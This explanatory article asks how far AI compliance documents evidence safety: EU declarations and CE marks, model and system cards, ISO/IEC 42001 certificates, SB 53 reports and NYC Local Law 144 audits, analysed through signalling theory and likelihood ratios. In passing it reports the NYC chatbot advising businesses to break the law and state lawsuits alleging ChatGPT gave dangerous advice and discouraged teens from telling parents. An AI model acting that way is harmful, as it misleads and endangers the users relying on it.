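# Compliance statements as evidence of AI safety and what readers can infer from them

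## What compliance statements are and when they carry information

A compliance statement is a published claim by a company, or by someone it pays, that a product or practice meets a law, standard or policy. In AI, the main forms are declarations of conformity, model cards, system cards, transparency reports and certificates. Companies write them for regulators, customers and the public, and many readers treat them as evidence that a system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on whether a company with an unsafe system could have published the same statement.

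Suppose a city wants to buy an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for housing support, which form to send and when it is due. The vendor sends a declaration of conformity, a model card and a certificate. A procurement officer with a few weeks and no laboratory has to decide how much these documents should raise the city's confidence in the assistant.

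In spring 2024 reporters found that New York City's chatbot for small business owners was advising businesses to break the law. Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) that the city had still not taken it down days later. The then mayor, Eric Adams, said the city was working on the problems, and according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) the site now warned visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice". The chatbot was still running after Adams left office, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the tool, which he considered unusable.

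### The documents

A declaration of conformity is a signed document in which the provider, the company that wants to sell a product, states on its own responsibility that the product meets the applicable EU law. The EU's AI Act requires one for each system it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 47* page, the provider must identify the system, state that it meets the Act's requirements, and keep the declaration available to the authorities for 10 years.

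CE marking, the pair of letters on toys and phone chargers, tells buyers that the provider has made such a declaration. No central EU body grants it, as the European Union's *CE marking* guide explains. Where the law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer checks its own product and affixes the mark. For many higher-risk products it must first go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products before sale, usually at the manufacturer's expense. The mark refers to the product as it was when it reached the market. For a bicycle helmet that is a minor qualification, but a vendor may change an AI assistant every few weeks. (The provider does have to keep the declaration behind the mark up to date.)

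Model cards, by contrast, began as a proposal from a group of researchers, most of them at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that people had no way to learn about a trained model's systematic errors before deploying it, so the public found the errors instead. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

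As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each released model come with a record, or card, of one to two pages. It would list the model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, the data used to test it, and its results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. Readers could then see a bad result for older women, for example, even if the average was good. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs showed that the program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it gave other groups that label. A similar card for the city's assistant would give error rates for each benefit and for each language in which residents write.

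Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to help buyers compare models and choose between them, not to serve as proof. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

A system card is a longer document in which the developer of a major model describes its safety tests and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies often call these documents model cards too, although strictly a model card covers only the model and a system card covers the whole product around it. The distinction matters to the city if its vendor built the assistant on another company's model, because the vendor will then have added the benefit rules, instructions and filters itself. Contents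 also differ between developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasized environmental footprint and community governance.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, meaning one of the largest by training computation. Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They make those assessments under a safety framework, the company's own published rules for testing its most capable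 models and for the safeguards each result requires. A developer can meet the duty by putting all of this in a system card, so the same document may be called a system card or a transparency report.

A certificate is an outside body's statement that an organisation or product meets a named standard. The one in the city's file is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO, the international standards organisation, does not certify anyone itself, and its *Conformity assessment* page explains that a company has to go to an external certification body. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page describes the certificate as independent validation that the company "is taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" around AI. This claim is about the company's conduct, so a reader could accept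 it fully without learning anything about a particular product.

### Following a rule, meeting a rule, being safe

Readers of compliance statements tend to conflate three claims: that the company followed a rule, that the product meets the rule, and that the product is safe. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may keep a register of risks, train its staff and review incidents every quarter, as the standard asks, and an auditor may confirm all of it. The vendor can still ship an update in which its assistant quotes last year's income limits, breaching any accuracy requirement that the law or the contract sets for the product. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction between the standard, which deals mainly with organisational practices and processes, and the AI Act, which deals with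 individual AI systems.

A product can also comply with a rule and still do harm. Suppose a rule required public chatbots to warn users not to treat their answers as legal advice. New York's chatbot would have complied from April 2024 on, but it kept giving wrong answers. A resident who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify for a benefit, and so never applies, loses the money even if the page carries the warning.

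The three claims are easiest to confuse in CE marking, which public bodies describe somewhat differently. *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2017) says that consumers cannot assume a product with the mark is safe. It reports that about 800 products under the CE system were withdrawn from the European market each year because they were neither safe nor healthy. The Belgian economy ministry, FPS Economy, is more positive, telling the public that the mark offers "a certain guarantee of safety", provided that the manufacturer has affixed it properly.

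These positions are closer than they look. The Belgian proviso assumes that the manufacturer did the assessment and got it right, which a buyer cannot tell from the mark. The Dutch figure of eight hundred withdrawals a year is given without the total number of products on sale. The withdrawals could be a tiny share of that total, and inspectors presumably miss many unsafe products, so the figure shows that the mark can fail but not how often.

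### Costly signals and cheap talk

The economist Michael Spence studied this problem in the job market. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he considered an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and has to go by things the applicant can change, such as education. He asked when education would reveal anything about the applicant's productivity.

His numerical example has two groups of applicants. Each applicant in the first group is worth 1 to the employer and each in the second is worth 2, and schooling changes neither figure. The money, time and effort needed for a unit of education add up to 1 for a less productive applicant and one half for a more productive one. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

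If the threshold is 1.5 units, a less productive applicant who meets it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better to skip the education and take the wage of 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and does better to study. The employer is then right to believe that educated applicants are more productive, as with any threshold between 1 and 2. If the threshold is only 0.5, even a less productive applicant keeps 1.5 after paying for the education, so everyone studies and the employer can't use the diploma to tell applicants apart. Spence called it the critical assumption that the signal costs less capable people more, since otherwise everyone would invest in it in the same way.

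A compliance statement carries information when it is harder to make for a vendor whose assistant doesn't work than for one whose assistant does. A high fee alone doesn't create this difference. If a certification body charges every vendor the same large fee and fails nobody, it screens out small vendors and passes bad ones that can afford the fee. Writing a declaration takes either kind of vendor the same few hours, so it doesn't distinguish them. A demanding test does, because the vendor with the bad assistant has to rebuild it first or fail. Penalties for false statements can have a similar effect if they are enforced.

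Spence added that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not for others. Likewise, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may well separate orderly companies from disorderly ones but still be a poor guide to whether the city's assistant gets the housing rules right.

Much of what vendors write costs them the same whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of such claims. In its model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the message carries more information, in a precise sense, when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

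*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the idea with a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability regardless, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

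An AI vendor is mostly like the Sally who wants the better job regardless, because it wants the contract whether or not the assistant is good. But a failed deployment brings complaints and a lost renewal, so the vendor also has some interest in keeping the city from relying on the assistant for work it will visibly get wrong. When interests partly align like this, Sobel and Crawford's sender can still say something believable, provided it is vague.

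For example, suppose the quality of assistants is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The city wants to rely on an assistant exactly as much as its quality warrants, and the vendor wants the city to rely on it by 0.1 more (a bias of 0.1). Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the city's actual reliance and the level that side prefers. The vendor can't credibly report an exact figure, because vendors would inflate it, but it can credibly report "basic" for quality below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above. The city then relies on a "basic" assistant at 0.15, the middle of that range, and on a "strong" one at 0.65. A vendor whose assistant has a quality of 0.2 wants a reliance of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it reports "basic". With a bias of 0.1, the vendor can credibly convey at most two grades. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no cut-off would lead the vendor to report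 honestly, and the city should ignore the grade.

Farrell and Rabin observe that listeners judge credibility by asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" The same question is useful when reading a model card. Any vendor would like the city to believe that its assistant is accurate, but hardly any would gain from falsely admitting that it confuses two housing schemes, so the officer can take such an admission nearly at face value. They also point out that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so plain assurances are probably slightly better evidence than the theory implies.

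### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts all this on one scale. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the system is acceptable than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | acceptable) ÷ P(statement | not acceptable)

"Acceptable" means good enough for the job by a standard the city sets in advance, such as a maximum share of wrong answers about eligibility. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the reader's belief unchanged. In Spence's example, when the education threshold is 1.5, less productive applicants never get the education, so the ratio is infinite. When the threshold is 0.5, everyone gets it and the ratio is 1. The ratios for real documents fall somewhere between these extremes.

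Suppose that 60% of the benefits assistants on the market are acceptable, and that vendors issue a declaration for 95% of the acceptable ones and 90% of the unacceptable ones. The ratio of these two rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Out of 1,000 assistants, 570 of the 600 acceptable ones and 360 of the 400 unacceptable ones come with a declaration. Since 570 of the 930 declared assistants are acceptable, a declaration should raise the officer's estimate of the probability that an assistant is acceptable only from 60% to about 61%.

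The same sum in odds is quicker. A belief of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1; multiplied by the ratio, they become 1.58 to 1, or 61% again. (Several documents at once need more care, because they may all rest on the same tests.)

The officer needs to know how many bad vendors can issue the declaration, because the fact that 95% of good vendors issue it is not enough to judge its value as evidence. If only 30% of bad vendors could issue it, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2, and the officer's belief that the vendor is good would rise from 60% to 83%.

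Those percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for benefits assistants. For model cards, real data limit how much finding a card can raise belief that a model is acceptable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and found a card for 498 of them. If 60% are acceptable for some purpose, as assumed before, then 300 models are acceptable and 200 are not. Even if both models without a card were unacceptable, the ratio would be only 1.01, and finding a card would raise belief from 60% to 60.2%. Developers also have a commercial reason to publish a card whether or not their model is acceptable, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that cards had a moderate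 effect on downloads.

A model card's value as evidence must therefore come from its contents, which are uneven. Of the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues checked, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections frequently consist of general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", and describe no test protocol or observed failures. A developer could truthfully write that disclaimer about nearly any language model, good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

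A table of error rates for each benefit and each language is better evidence than a compliance statement. A vendor whose assistant works can publish accurate numbers that look good, but the vendor of a bad assistant would have to publish bad numbers, leave the table out or falsify it.

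## Identify the document, its signatory and the price of a false statement

Before reading the results in a document, the officer can learn something about how much the vendor risks by making a false statement in it. The risk varies with who signs the document, which law requires it, who may inspect the file behind it, and what the authorities can do if the statement is false.

| Document | Who signs it | Law that requires it | Who can inspect the file behind it | If it is false |
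|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity for a high-risk AI system | The provider | AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supervisory authorities, on request | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | None | The certification body and its accreditor | The body can withdraw the certificate |
| Transparency report on a frontier model | The developer | California's SB 53 | Nobody routinely; the developer must keep anything it redacts for five years | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
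| Model report under the EU code of practice | The developer | None, but the code helps developers meet binding duties | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching those duties |
| Model card or sales brochure | Often nobody by name | Usually none | Nobody, unless a regulator or court demands it | Consumer law and the contract |

A declaration of conformity contains the answers to several of these questions. It must give the name and position of the person who signed it, the law it refers to, any standards the provider applied, and the notified body, if one took part. The law is worth checking because it determines what the declaration covers. If the vendor delivers its assistant on a touchscreen kiosk, the declaration may cite only the EU's rules on radio equipment, which apply to the kiosk's hardware and not to the assistant's answers about housing support.

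### The EU route in which the vendor checks itself

Suppose the city is in the EU and the vendor treats its assistant as high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) identifies the relevant entry as point 5(a), which covers evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits. For these systems, the vendor follows a procedure called internal control. The first three steps below come from the Act's *Annex VI*, and the last two from its main text.

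1. The vendor checks its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, against the Act.
2. It goes through its own technical documentation, the file on how it built and tested the assistant, and judges whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It checks that its actual design process, and its monitoring after the sale, match that file.
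4. It signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, in digital form if the product is only software.
5. It registers itself and the assistant in an EU database. For a benefits system the entry is public and includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the technical documentation.

The vendor performs all of these steps itself. If it tested the assistant on 200 easy questions in one language, it also decides whether that was enough. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can demand the technical documentation. The AI Office usually takes over this role when one company made both the assistant and the model it runs on. The city has a right to the instructions for use but no general right to the technical documentation, so it would have to ask for access in the contract.

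The person who signs may also know less than a reader would assume. A vendor that builds on another company's model depends on that company for information about how the model fails. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, and the officer can ask whether they have done so.

Even a conscientious vendor will find some checks hard to do. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) observed that organisations often struggle to turn the Act's abstract duties into verifiable controls and tests. They proposed a list of checks, some on processes, such as whether a human operator can take over at any time, and some on behaviour, such as how the system copes with extreme cases. Two vendors could sign identical declarations after doing very different amounts of this work.

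There is still a reasonable case for internal control. The vendor knows its system best, outside assessors for AI are scarce, and notified bodies in other industries have sometimes approved dangerous products. The Commission can also move these systems to outside assessment after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, for now, the Act requires a notified body in fairly few cases. A biometric system, such as face recognition, needs one if no harmonised standard exists or if the provider has not applied the standard in full. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and products that follow it are legally presumed to conform. A provider that has applied the standard in full may choose internal control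 instead. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws prescribe, often with a notified body. The other uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, go through internal control. If the city's vendor advertises that a notified body approved its benefits assistant under the AI Act, the officer should ask what the approval covers, because the Act provides for no such step.

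### Deciding that the rules do not apply

Before any of this, the vendor decides whether its system is high-risk at all. (Employers make a similar decision for themselves under New York City's law on hiring software.) A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions:

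- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The city's assistant could fall on either side of this line. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions sorting documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations among the draft guidelines' examples of support tasks that may qualify for the exemption. An assistant that only tells residents which form to send performs a similar task. But the law firm Freshfields reads the same guidelines as treating AI as high-risk when it materially influences decisions about access to services such as benefits, and human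 involvement alone does not change that.

Suppose a resident types in her income and household size, and the assistant replies that she doesn't qualify. That is close to an evaluation of eligibility, and it is arguably profiling, which covers the automated evaluation of someone's economic situation. If she then never applies, no official will review the answer. The vendor may still argue that the entry covers only tools the authority itself uses to decide claims. If that reading is correct, the assistant would not be on the list, and the vendor would have no assessment to document and nothing to register.

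A vendor that accepts its system is on the list but claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale, give that documentation to the authorities on request, and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty. Parliament and the Council kept it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains, but simplified the entry. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, deleted two items from the entry: the short summary of the vendor's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. The entry will still name the condition the vendor relies on, such as preparatory work, but won't explain why it applies.

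The lawmakers called the lighter entry more proportionate on the grounds that exempt systems pose no significant risk. But the vendor itself makes that judgment about its system, and the summary would have helped outsiders check it. The officer can ask the vendor for the full assessment, which must exist once the duty applies.

### The new dates and what a CE mark can mean today

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

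The city may have to wait longer than that. If a vendor lawfully puts the first unit of a system on the market before the new date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt unless the design changes significantly. For systems that public authorities use, this exemption ends on August 2, 2030, so a city could lawfully buy an assistant in 2029 that has never been through a conformity assessment. A vendor that changes its assistant every few weeks might lose the exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant.

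A CE mark under the AI Act therefore means little in December 2026. The mark refers to the Act's high-risk requirements and to any other EU product laws that call for a mark. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements and the definition of a high-risk system. It did not postpone the rules on declarations, marks and registration, but those rules depend on the postponed provisions.

So if the officer finds a CE mark on the assistant today, it either belongs to another product law or is the vendor's claim to have met the AI rules early. An early claim may reflect real work, which the vendor can show by producing the technical documentation. Without the documentation, the claim is a voluntary statement about rules that do not yet bind the vendor. Once the rules apply, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and mid-sized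 companies, whichever is lower).

### California's SB 53

California's law covers the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An assistant's misstatement of the income limit for housing support falls far outside this definition.

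A large developer must publish its safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A promise to consider outside testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of outside testing before every launch. The law therefore makes specific promises more believable but also gives companies a reason to make vague ones.

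SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable given what the developer knew.

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and an outside laboratory later proves that it does. The developer has not broken the law if it ran sensible tests and believed the results, but it probably has if its own staff had already found the problem. A transparency report is therefore better evidence of what the developer believed than of whether the model is safe.

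The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer is subject to the ban but not the fine. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to the committee, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosures. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, and both are exempt from public records requests. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify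 the redactions as far as protecting that information allows.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That seems plausible for interviews and blog posts, where companies can stay silent without penalty. The objection is weaker for a large developer's transparency report, which must summarise the risk assessments and their results.

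### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) noted before the bill was signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, the public will see the frameworks but generally not the incident reports.

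The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Developers sign it to show how they meet their existing duties under the AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to write and send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

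The California public thus gets a summary of every large developer's risk assessment for a new frontier model, while the European public may get nothing, even when the regulator holds a long report on the model. A developer probably takes more care over a document when a regulator can question it and impose a fine. But the officer cannot read the European report and knows only that it should exist.

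Vendors may also mention the code in their sales material. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect and granting no presumption of conformity. A vendor that writes "our model's developer has signed the code" is reporting another company's commitment, which does not mean that an authority has found the model compliant.

### How consumer law reaches voluntary claims

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no general rule requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour in their models. But a company can still be liable for safety claims it makes voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella's examples are a company that conceals known security weaknesses and one whose claims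 about its safeguards prove inaccurate. Unlike SB 53, consumer protection law can apply to a model card for a small model or a line in a brochure.

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, cites an unnamed source who said each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. With these, it could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

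Eight states sued OpenAI the same day under their own consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) lists Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, each with a separate case in state court. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt others or themselves, and its Attorney General accused the company of lying to Iowans. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

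A subpoena shows that the FTC wants evidence, and a complaint sets out what a state hopes to prove, so the officer should not treat either as a finding that OpenAI or Anthropic deceived anyone. They do show that authorities are willing to treat safety claims as grounds for a lawsuit, which should make careless claims a little less attractive.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it usually seeks an order, and the company can face penalties if it breaches that order. State laws often allow penalties for a first violation.

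### What a false statement costs

Suppose a large developer in California could launch a model a month earlier by writing in its transparency report that it had completed a safety test which is in fact unfinished. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. If the chance that the state ever imposes it is 5%, the expected cost is

0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

The expected penalty is less than one hour's revenue for a large company under SB 53, whose revenue must exceed $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour.

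Revenue isn't profit, and some customers would have bought the model a month later anyway. If the earlier launch adds only $2 million in profit, a false statement with a 5% chance of the full $1 million penalty still leaves the company $1.95 million ahead on average. Even certain punishment would not deter it, because the maximum for one violation is half the gain. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill, a 20% chance of the full penalty would have been enough to cancel the gain. The state could also count several violations, but it would take 40, each with a 5% chance of the full penalty, to bring the expected penalty to $2 million.

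The usual reply is that the fine is a small part of what a company risks. Suppose the lie has the same 5% chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost the developer the $1 million fine, $60 million in profit from contracts lost as its reputation suffers, and $20 million in lawsuits. The expected cost is now 5% of $81 million, or about $4 million, and lying is no longer profitable. Consumer cases can cost far more. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social media platforms. Company lawyers will have noticed that figure, but the case concerned harm to teenagers on a huge scale, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a false sentence in a transparency report.

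In this example, the company gains from lying only if the chance of discovery is below about 2.5%. The penalties and the revenue threshold come from the bill and the law, but the other figures are assumptions. The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery, which can differ between sentences in the same document. The city's vendor might claim that its assistant answers 95% of housing questions correctly and that its managers review risks every quarter. City staff can check the first claim by asking the assistant a few hundred questions during a trial, but they may never learn whether the second is true. The first claim is riskier to invent, so it deserves more weight.

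## Find out what the rule behind the statement requires

Even if the vendor's statement is true, and the vendor would face serious consequences if it were not, the officer still has to find out which rule the vendor has complied with, because "compliant" means only that a product or company meets a particular rule. For bicycle helmets, compliance can be very informative. Under the European standard EN 1078, a laboratory drops the helmet onto a steel anvil with a dummy head inside, and the helmet fails if the head's peak deceleration exceeds 250 times the acceleration of gravity. A buyer who trusts the laboratory therefore learns from the word "compliant" how the helmet performed in a crash test.

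Few rules for AI work like this. To see how much a rule requires, the officer can ask whether it sets a pass mark, who wrote it, and whether it governs the product or the way the company works. If there is no pass mark, a bad product can comply as easily as a good one. The author matters because companies usually prefer loose rules for themselves, although they may also know best what is feasible. Following a rule about procedures doesn't show that the product works.

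| Rule | Pass mark | Who wrote it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1078 for bicycle helmets | Yes, in numbers | A European standards committee | The product |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No figure; accuracy must be "appropriate" | EU lawmakers, with standards bodies adding detail | The product and the provider's procedures |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | The City Council and a city agency | Employers' duty to test hiring software and publish results |
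| Safety framework under SB 53 | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer | The developer's tests and safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None for the product | An international standards committee | The organisation's management of its AI work |

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use, which the city has a right to see. A vendor might state 80% and argue that this is appropriate for a benefits assistant, so the officer should look up the figure before giving any weight to the declaration.

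### A hiring law without a pass mark

Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than most rules for AI. It covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records two drafts and two public hearings. Employers, auditors and civil rights groups commented. Research on those comments found that industry lobbying influenced the definition of the software covered and helps explain why the audits address race and sex but not disability, pregnancy or age.

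According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such software without ensuring that it has had a bias audit and giving the required notices. An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

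The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If the software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. For software that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

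Employment lawyers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, a lower ratio generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The EEOC has called this a rule of thumb. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination, which probably include the four-fifths rule.

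Local Law 144 does not set 0.8 or any other threshold. An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it commissions the audit, publishes the summary and notifies candidates. It may be breaking other discrimination laws, but the statement "we comply with Local Law 144" would be true. Yet when the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias.

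### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so these numbers don't necessarily show mass evasion. The law covers the software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

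If 5 out of 100 employers publish an audit, everyone may be complying, because only those 5 use software that the law covers. But 40 could be using it, with 35 of them breaking the law. An outsider would see the same 5 audits in both cases. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation or the result of a lawful decision that none was required.

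The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided its software is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but keep it private to limit its legal risk, may have posted it where applicants don't find it, or may have sent its notices by email. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had no audit because of the law. It said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs.

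The officer has no sound basis here for reading the silence harshly, even though people often read silence too kindly. It would be better to ask the employer what software it uses and how much weight it gives the scores.

The published audits may be an unusually favourable selection. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio of 0.7 can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and the law offers no protection against that. A single continuous violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, which a company's lawyers may consider the smaller risk. Wright and colleagues could not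 prove that employers were withholding bad results, but they knew of one that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 and did not answer when they asked why.

### What the published audits measured

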